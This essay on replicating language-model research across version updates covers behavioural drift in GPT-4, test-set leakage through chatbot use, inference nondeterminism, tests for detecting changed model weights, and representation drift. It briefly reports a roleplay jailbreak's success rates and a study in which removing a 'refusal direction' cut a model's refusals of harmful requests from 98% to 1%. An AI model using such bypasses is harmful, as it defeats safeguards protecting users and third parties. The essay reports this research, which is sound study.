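Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires most of its abilities in the expensive initial training, while the cheaper training that follows mainly affects how it behaves. They therefore expected abilities to stay much the same between updates and behaviour to vary considerably. In a later set of slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described needing "slightly different prompts" to bring out the same capability.

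GPT-4's score on 50 programming problems fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version because of how the June version formatted its answers. It put marks around its code so that the code would display neatly on a web page, although the prompt had asked for the code only, and the website that tested the code rejected it because of those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper never checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for their revision, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. That is a difference of only nine problems, so it isn't strong evidence of improvement, but it shows no sign of the earlier fall.

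On the Wikipedia task, GPT-4 had to write its output in a format that another program, LangChain, could read. In one example from March, it correctly worked out that two people were both Democrats but used the wrong format, so LangChain returned an error message. So at least part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may also come from a change in formatting rather than better research.

In another test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes or no" in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter of the answer.

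I think the reply refutes the claim that GPT-4 had become generally less able. But its reasoning about training applies less well to updates that also change the model's knowledge, such as the January 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A change in behaviour is enough to break a replication. If a psychologist had used GPT-4 in place of survey respondents and asked it all 1,506 poll questions, she would have received about 1,470 opinions in March 2023. In June she would have received about 333, with the model declining most of the other questions and saying that an AI has no personal opinions. She would have lost more than three quarters of her data, regardless of what the model had learned about public opinion.

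If a newer version of a model stops answering a researcher's questions, she could reword them until it answers again. This is a fair way to test the claim that a language model *can* reproduce the results of opinion polls, but if the original claim was about how the model answers a standard question, the new wording makes it a different experiment. Rewording also lets her stop as soon as she gets the answers she expected.

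Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes were a serious problem for researchers and for people who build software on these models. OpenAI offered snapshots, but at the time it kept each one available for only a few months.

Explanations for the 2023 changes are mostly guesswork. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia, suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have accidentally made GPT-4 less talkative about prime numbers while training it to avoid offensive or dangerous answers. Kapoor suggested that the newer training data might have contained fewer primes. Neither had access to the training data. OpenAI wrote on July 20, 2023 that most of its measures had improved but that performance might have got worse on some tasks.

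The results on sensitive questions are compatible with McKeown's suggestion. Chen and colleagues also tried a "jailbreak", a story that tells the model to play an amoral character with no restrictions. Under this attack, GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions directly in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%, so if OpenAI strengthened its safeguards that spring, it did so mainly in GPT-4.

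### Stable averages and unstable answers

Some results changed much less. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points and GPT-3.5's by less than 1. Both models improved slightly on the visual puzzles. Chen and colleagues also mention ChatLog, an earlier project that automatically recorded ChatGPT's responses over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5%. A researcher who had reported only average scores on tests like these could have repeated her study a few months later and reached a similar conclusion.

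Individual answers changed more than the averages. Between March and June, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers on the medical exam. Its accuracy fell by 4.2 points, so at most 8.2% of its answers went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, but its score stayed almost the same.

Some answers would have changed without an update, because the models still picked their words partly at random. Chen and colleagues checked this for the opinion polls by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, they differed on 27%, too many to explain by the randomness seen in those reruns. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, so someone who checked only the response rate would have missed these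 changes.

Changes in individual answers matter for studies of particular items. A psycholinguist may care less about the percentage of sentences a model understands than about which ones it gets wrong, because she wants to compare its mistakes with people's. An update could leave that percentage about the same but change the pattern of mistakes considerably.

Chen and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many answers to the visual puzzles changed. According to the main text, more than 90% of the outputs were identical in March and June, but according to a caption, more than 60% changed. They published their prompts and the models' responses, so readers can work out the correct figure.

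All of this evidence comes from comparing two versions of each of two models, both now more than three years old. It shows that an update can change some answers drastically while barely changing average scores on other tasks. We can't infer from it how much GPT-5.5 Instant changed in May or June 2026.

### Rerunning published research

Social scientists now use language models for routine tasks such as sorting thousands of news articles by topic, and a change of version can affect their findings even when they aren't studying the model itself. Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling address this in a paper on replication in political science, which Palmer (2025) lists as under review. Barrie (2025), a sociologist at New York University, says the paper concludes that current uses of language models in political science don't meet basic standards of reproducibility. A study that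 falls short of those standards may still be correct, but other researchers will have trouble checking it.

Research on the models themselves raises similar worries. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports a series of replication experiments on studies of how language models behave.

To rerun a study properly, a researcher first needs to know which version it used. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Of these, 91% gave the prompts and 53% linked to a working code repository, but only 62 (29%) gave the model version or the dates of the experiment. Peer-reviewed papers included this information more often than preprints did (40% against 23%).

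The March and June versions that Chen and colleagues compared both date from this period. If one of the other 150 papers reports that "GPT-4" readily gives its opinion on political questions, a reader can't tell whether the result came from the version that answered 97.6% of such questions or the one that answered 22.1%.

Small samples make it harder to tell whether a model has changed. Balloccu and colleagues found that many papers tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 examples. They calculate that when a model gets about half of ten right-or-wrong questions right, two scores must differ by more than 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. An unchanged model could score 5 out of 10 one month and 7 the next.

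Researchers could get better evidence by putting the same questions to each new version as it appears and keeping all the answers. Chen and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring in 2023. Metaxa and Engler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called for continuing monitoring of language models in politics so that policymakers and the public can see how AI systems affect political life. Regular monitoring would at least show how large the changes usually are, which a single comparison of two versions can't do.

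### When the test becomes training data

Repeated testing has its own problem, because a company may train the next version on the test. Researchers have long worried that models learn benchmark questions from web pages during their initial training. Balloccu and colleagues point out that test questions can also reach the training data through researchers' own conversations with ChatGPT, even if the test has never appeared on the web. They call this indirect data leaking.

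Such a leak may also do more damage than a copy of the test on a web page. A researcher usually adds instructions that explain the task, and sometimes worked examples with the correct answers. Balloccu and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on text with instructions improved a model's performance even when the text didn't include the answers. The added wording also makes the questions harder for the company to recognise and remove.

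To estimate how much data had leaked, Balloccu and colleagues relied on OpenAI's data policy. The company said that it might train on content from the ChatGPT web page but not on content sent through the API. Before March 1, 2023, it reserved the right to use API data too. Of the 212 papers, 90 (about 42%) had used the web page. For these 90, they worked out which datasets the researchers had used and how much of each.

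One review counted 4,714,753 examples from 263 datasets that researchers had entered into ChatGPT. For more than half of the datasets, they had entered over 95% of the material. Most of the papers that leaked data appeared before OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the web page until September, often because it was free.

Researchers had written some of the datasets for individual studies, including exams in medicine, law and psychology, and tests of the model's sense of humour and political leanings. They never published some of these, so OpenAI may be the only organisation besides the authors with a copy. Keeping a test private normally protects it well against contamination, but not if its author types it into the product.

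The total could be too high or too low. When a paper didn't say how much of a dataset it used, Balloccu and colleagues generally assumed that it had used all of it. This is plausible even for papers that used the chat page, because unofficial programs for sending it questions in bulk appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch, and many of the papers mentioned using them. But the count leaves out unpublished experiments and any questions that researchers tried while working on their prompts. Where several papers used the same dataset, it includes only the largest leak.

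OpenAI could have trained on the 4.7 million examples, but nobody outside the company knows whether it trained on any of them. Users could opt out, although Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that the researchers behind these papers had done so. OpenAI later used people's votes to train GPT-4o, but that doesn't show that it trained on the text of anyone's test questions. Some of the older datasets may already have been in the models' initial training data, in which case entering them into the chatbot might have made little difference.

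Balloccu and colleagues cite work by Rachith Aiyappa and others, who found that ChatGPT did better after updates on benchmarks that an earlier team had given it. The improvement could mean that OpenAI had trained on those questions, or just that the newer version was better at the task.

A researcher could separate these explanations by writing 200 questions, entering a random 100 into the ordinary chat page, and keeping the rest private. After the next update, she would send all 200 to the new version through the API. General improvement should raise scores on both halves. If the new version got 85% of the exposed questions right but only 75% of the private ones, the gap would be evidence that it had been trained on the exposed ones, although with 100 questions in each half, a ten-point gap could still be chance. She wouldn't need access to the old version, but if sending the private questions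 to the new version exposed them too, she could use them only once.

When the training process is open, researchers can control how much of a test leaks into the training data. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a team including Stella Biderman trained models of different sizes from scratch on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The team could then measure how each extra copy changed the score. The experiment concerns leaks in the initial training, so it doesn't show what happens when a company trains on its users' conversations.

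Chen and colleagues tried to avoid contamination in their programming task by using the 50 newest easy problems on the website LeetCode, whose solutions first appeared in December 2022. They also sent their questions through the API, and OpenAI's policy by then was not to train on API data. But they published all of the questions and answers so that others could check their work, and any company that collects text from the web can now train on them. If a new model does well on those 1,000 prime and composite numbers, it may have learned to test for primes or seen the answers.

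## Can an outsider tell new weights from ordinary variation?

A chatbot's answers can differ from last month's even if the company hasn't replaced the weights, because random sampling alone makes answers vary. At a temperature of zero, however, the same prompt should always get the same answer.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through one model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

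The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. A company's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The probabilities for one user's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

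He's group rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Researchers who run an open-weight model can choose to accept that overhead, but users of a hosted chatbot are bound by the provider's choice.

The same noise shows up on commercial services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Each probability varied slightly around a steady average. To tell whether a model has changed, an outsider therefore has to compare averages over many answers.

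### A daily rhythm in one physics question

Averaging only helps if the average stays the same over time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this on one snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. They gave it a multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad about two batteries and two light bulbs. The question had four statements, only one of them correct, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly judged true or false. They asked the question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the same prompts and a temperature of 1. The resulting series of 6,930 answers is complete except for one day lost to a technical problem.

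The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend. Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. To decide which waves were real, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and looked for waves stronger than 95% of those in the shuffled versions at the same frequency. Six waves passed this test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By their calculation, the six account for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together shift the score by up to 0.139 from lowest to highest.

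No wave stood out at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. A daily wave whose strength follows a weekly cycle produces waves at 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The 21.0-hour period matches their data exactly. The nearest they found to 28.0 hours was 30.9 hours, and they attribute the gap to the limited resolution of the analysis.

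I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested each of about 88 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about four should have appeared significant by chance.

The total variance also leaves very little for a rhythm to explain. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers from a stable model would have a variance of about 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The published strengths of the six waves imply that the actual variance of the averages was about 0.0069. Random noise can still produce the 20% figure, because it contains waves of every length and the strongest few always add up to a noticeable share of the variance. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and code, so someone could repeat the analysis with a correction for multiple tests.

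Even a solid result would cover only one question and one model, as Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge. It would show that a rhythm can exist under a fixed snapshot name, but not how large the rhythm is for other tasks or other companies' models.

It also wouldn't show the cause. OpenAI might send some requests to a compressed model at busy times, or to data centres with different hardware. The batch sizes that He's group studied also change with demand, though there is no obvious reason why the resulting differences in rounding should make answers worse on average. New weights are an unlikely explanation, since the scores would have to go back up within hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest repeating the test on a model that runs on a researcher's own computer, where other people's traffic can't affect it.

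Chauvin and colleagues happened to track the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change. This makes a large, lasting change during the physics study unlikely. It provides little evidence about a daily rhythm, because their method compares the average over one 24-hour period with the average over the next.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading data collection evenly over at least a full week. This is sensible even if the rhythm they reported turns out to be noise, because a study that collects all its answers in one afternoon could coincide with a server fault.

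### Three faults at Anthropic

Claude's answers did get worse for several weeks in 2025, and retraining was not the reason. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three faults in the systems that serve the models:

| Fault | Effect | Models | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out by September 18 |
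| Wrong server settings | Unsuitable tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 (Opus), August 25 – September 2 (Sonnet) |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates); rolled back September 4 (Haiku) and September 12 (Opus 3) |

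The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%. Two laboratories testing "Sonnet 4" on the same day could therefore have got different results only because they bought access from different companies.

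Anthropic took weeks to work this out, even with access to its own systems. Users began complaining in early August, but the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

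Anthropic says in the same document that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, and the statement doesn't cover OpenAI's practice.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose misrouted requests scored 25 percentage points lower on some test. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average score would have fallen by only 4 points. A researcher would need a large test to detect a change of that size.

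The usual calculation assumes that each version of the model gets its own set of n independent questions. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, so an unchanged model triggers a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real change of the assumed size four times out of five.

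GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% in 2023. The formula gives about 28 questions per version for detecting a fall that large, and about 1,440 for a fall from 84% to 80%. The difference between the two accuracies is squared in the formula, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces this number. Questions vary in difficulty, and with separate sets one version may simply get the harder ones. With a shared set, only the questions where one version is right and the other wrong matter. If b is the share that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right, then

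n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If the score again falls from 84% to 80%, with 8% of the questions going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the researcher needs about 580 questions to detect the fall instead of 1,440. Those changes add up to 12% of the questions, which is about the share of answers GPT-4 changed on the medical exam. If 4% of the answers got worse and none improved, she would need only about 190 questions. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, 16.8% of the questions would go from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right, and she would again need 1,440.

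An outsider can only tell new weights from ordinary variation if she kept the old version's answer to each question, since she may no longer be able to run that version. An average score in a published table isn't enough.

Tschisgale and Wulff's 6,930 answers give a precise estimate of how GPT-4o did on one problem about batteries. Finding out whether it got better or worse at physics would require many different problems.

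Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. Someone who runs a 5% test every week for a year has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, scores that average no more than 1 when nothing has changed. A monitoring program can multiply them together as new answers arrive. If nothing changes, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

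### Comparing whole answers

Marking answers as right or wrong discards most of the information in them. Two versions of a chatbot can score the same but use quite different words. A test that compares the text directly can detect the change with fewer questions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. The researcher first collects several answers to each of about 25 prompts from the model she wants to use as a reference. For a closed model, this would be the same service at an earlier date. Later she sends the same prompts to the service again. She then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. From the average counts she calculates

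D = (similarity among old answers) + (similarity among new answers) − 2 × (similarity between old and new)

If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match at only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. To test whether 6 is too large to be chance, she pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, she concludes that the two sets came from different distributions.

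With ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text.) It also detected further training more than half the time after a model had gone through 1,000 examples once. The test worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so someone looking for new weights may not need to guess what the company trained on.

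Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed detectably from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The difference a test detects can be trivial, though. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that the test of Gao and colleagues rejected one service's copy of Mistral-7B every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

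Their own test compares ranks. For each of 100 prompts, the researcher gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model on her own computer. She uses the trusted copy to score how unexpected the tokens in each of the 101 answers are, then notes the rank of the service's answer. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers cluster at one end or in the middle, the models differ. Each prompt goes to the service only once and can be an ordinary user's question, so a dishonest provider would have trouble recognising the test and treating it differently.

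Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that secretly replaced anything from none to all of their answers. Averaged over that range, the test detected a hidden prompt designed to remove the model's restrictions 86% to 90% of the time. It detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time, but 8-bit compression only 5% to 13% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 5% for an unchanged model. The test requires a trusted copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models.

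### Watching the probabilities

Monitoring is much cheaper if the service returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send "x", request a single token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these over several requests to cancel out the noise from batching, then compare the averages from two periods, again using random regrouping to judge whether the difference could be chance.

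They tested this on open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. They graded each method by a common measure, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method got 0.915, and running it hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14. Repeatedly giving the model 100 algebra questions got 0.878 and would cost $332, while the test of Gao and colleagues got 0.670 and would cost $146. Their method could even detect ordinary retraining on a single example.

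Researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights hadn't changed, so the companies hosting them must have altered something. The researchers detected none on OpenAI's own 19 services. They had no record of actual changes to check against, so they used a strict threshold to avoid false alarms and may have missed small changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

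In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. For the rest, they search for prompts where two or more options for the first token of the answer are nearly tied, so the token keeps switching between them even at temperature zero. The answer to such a prompt is extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights.

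A small change in raw scores can be easier to detect at a low temperature, because the model divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have equal raw scores, each has a 50% chance. If retraining then raises one score by 0.05, that token's chance rises only to about 51% at a temperature of 1, and it would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%, so the model almost never picks the other token.

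The monitoring program collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts at the start, and three more answers to each whenever it checks. If a prompt still has an exact two-way tie, three new answers will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand. In tests on altered models, the method scored 0.90 for about $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a temperature-zero version of Gao and colleagues' test, scored 0.88 for $67.

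Chauvin and colleagues found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 inexpensive services. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The other seven had no such direct confirmation.

Neither of these methods would work on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature. Outsiders can still compare its answers, but that costs more.

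### What a positive result leaves open

None of these tests identifies which part of the service changed. Chauvin and colleagues say that their method doesn't distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change. Sometimes there are clues in the output. Stray Thai characters suggest a fault, and knowledge of more recent events suggests new training, unless the product has looked them up. Usually only the company can confirm the cause.

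Some OpenAI models return a code called `system_fingerprint` that identifies the configuration behind each answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and concluded that no name, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify one system. But a new code could mean new weights or just new serving software, so the code can't identify the cause of a change either.

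A test that finds no change can also have missed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test of Gao and colleagues on companies that resell access to other firms' models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as genuine, because the test covers only the prompts that someone tried. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test that, when it finds no change, reports how large a change it could have missed. In experiments with deliberately altered models, the change was concentrated in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. Letting the model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering also hid most of the change.

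These tests also don't measure representation drift. If a company swapped two units in one layer of a model, along with the next layer's weights for those units, every answer would stay the same, so no test of outputs could detect the swap. But a probe that relied on the first unit would now receive the second unit's activation. In the toy example, the activations (1, 3) would become (3, 1), and the probe's output would jump from 0.62 to more than 0.99. Retraining on a single example, by contrast, can trigger the most sensitive output tests even if it barely changes the activations.

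## What happens to internal representations when a model is trained further?

No outsider has measured how much the representations inside ChatGPT or Claude change when the models are retrained, because the companies don't release activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes comparing the meaning of a closed model's outputs before and after training as a substitute. Like the other tests of outputs, this measures behaviour rather than representations, so direct evidence has to come from open-weight models.

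### How an update spreads through the layers

Training changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. For the same input x, the layer's weighted sums change from Wx to

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

In the toy layer from earlier, the weight change ΔW (new minus old) has rows (−0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). For x = (2, 1), ΔWx is (−0.4, 0.1), which is the change from the old activations (1, 3) to the new ones (0.6, 3.1).

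The next layer then receives a different input. If its weights change from V to V + ΔV and its input moves from h to h + d, its weighted sums change by

(V + ΔV)(h + d) − Vh = ΔV·h + (V + ΔV)·d

The first term comes from the layer's own new weights. The second comes from changes in earlier layers and remains even if ΔV is zero.

In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model with a large lookup table that feeds into its second layer. Wu trained only entries in this table and kept all other weights fixed. The activations for some mathematics problems didn't move in layer 1, which comes before the table, but they moved by 4% of their original length in layer 12, 9% in layer 24 and 36% in layer 48. So a researcher who probes layer 40 can't assume that her activations are the same just because nobody retrained layer 40.

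Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer, but the later layers often change more. Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, mainly changed its later layers, according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). The amount of change also depends on the task. In *SliceFine* (2025), training a model to recognise paraphrases barely changed its representations, while training it to judge sentiment or grammar changed the later layers more.

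### Three measures of drift

The simplest measure of the change is relative distance, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h and h′ are the old and new activations for the same input and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the toy example, it is about 0.13.

A second measure is cosine similarity, c = (h·h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖). It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the toy example it is 0.99.

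These two measures can give very different impressions of the same change. If ρ is the new length divided by the old, then

(relative distance)² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.966 are 26% of their length apart, even though the similarity is close to 1. The squared drift between two vectors can be split into a part due to the change in length and a part due to the change in direction. In Wu's experiments, direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift on mathematics and programming problems.

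The third measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), looks at many inputs together. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019. The researcher puts the old activations into a matrix X, with one row per input, and the new ones into a matrix Y. She subtracts the average from each column and calculates

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. XXᵀ is a table of how similar each input is to every other input in the old version, and YYᵀ is the same table for the new version. In effect, CKA measures how well the two tables match.

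CKA therefore misses any change that leaves the similarities between inputs alone. Suppose an update rotates the whole space, so that Y = XQ for some rotation Q. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

A quarter turn sends each pair (a, b) to (−b, a), so the toy activations (1, 3) become (−3, 1). The similarity tables stay identical and CKA is exactly 1, but the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0 and the relative distance is 141%. The probe from the earlier example, which gave 0.62 for this sentence, would now give 0.004.

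Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of activations are, stays at 1 if two units swap places. It also stays at 1 if the same vector is added to every activation, because CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing. A high CKA after retraining therefore means that the model still groups inputs in much the same way, but a particular direction in its activations may now represent something different.

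*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed ten residual networks through a series of tasks and found that much of the drift in their representations approximately preserved the similarities between inputs. In the earliest of the four stages, however, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

The measures can also rank two updates in opposite orders. Wu found that one way of training Qwen moved the activations for mathematics problems by 97% and gave a CKA of 0.37, while another moved them by only 64% but gave a CKA of 0.13. Comparing drift across papers therefore requires that they used the same measure.

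### What a base model keeps when it becomes a chatbot

Several teams have compared a base model with the chatbots or specialised models that others made from it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. They gave Llama-7B short texts that placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes, then asked what one box contained. They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that produced the answer.

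A circuit of 72 heads was enough. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, Llama-7B's accuracy stayed the same. They then tested the same 72 heads in three models made from Llama-7B by further training:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations shared by users | 67% | 65% |
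| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small add-on to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. The heads also did the same job in each model, passing along the position of the right box in the text. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, its answers improved, so the models' representations must have been fairly compatible. The arithmetic models' own circuits were larger, with 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

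Vicuna is the most relevant of these models because it was trained on chatbot conversations. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one skill, and a list of attention heads describes a mechanism only coarsely. The same heads could do the same job with noticeably different activations.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four properties of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after post-training. To study factual knowledge, they used pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France." While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one of its activation vectors with the corresponding vector from the true statement and recorded how far the model's verdict moved towards "true." They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the model uses the fact.

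The Llama maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. This may overstate the agreement a little, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps.

Activation vectors from the base model almost always worked when moved into the post-trained model, but vectors moved the other way often failed. Post-training seems to have added new ways of representing facts without making the old ones unusable.

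In one study, researchers found a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and probes based on it transferred well. They found a refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests, but it changed a lot after post-training.

The Instruct version of Llama, which had gone through full post-training, refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut it to 95%. This is unsurprising, since the base model refused 21% of harmful requests and had little refusal behaviour to represent.

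A comparison between two post-trained models may be the most relevant to successive chatbots, if OpenAI makes each version by post-training the same base model again. Besides Instruct, Du and colleagues used a version of Llama post-trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on a different, public dataset. Removing that model's refusal direction from Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%. Adding it made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, almost as many as adding its own direction did. So the two models represented refusal in partly the same way, though each had learned to refuse in separate training that started from the same base model.

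The fourth property was confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answers, which often differs between base and chat models. "Entropy neurons" adjust this confidence, but these were largely the same neurons before and after post-training, so they don't explain the difference.

These results suggest that studies of a chatbot's factual knowledge may replicate better after an update than studies of refusal, which post-training is meant to change. But the evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a company could also change the base model.

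### Learning from its own answers or from someone else's

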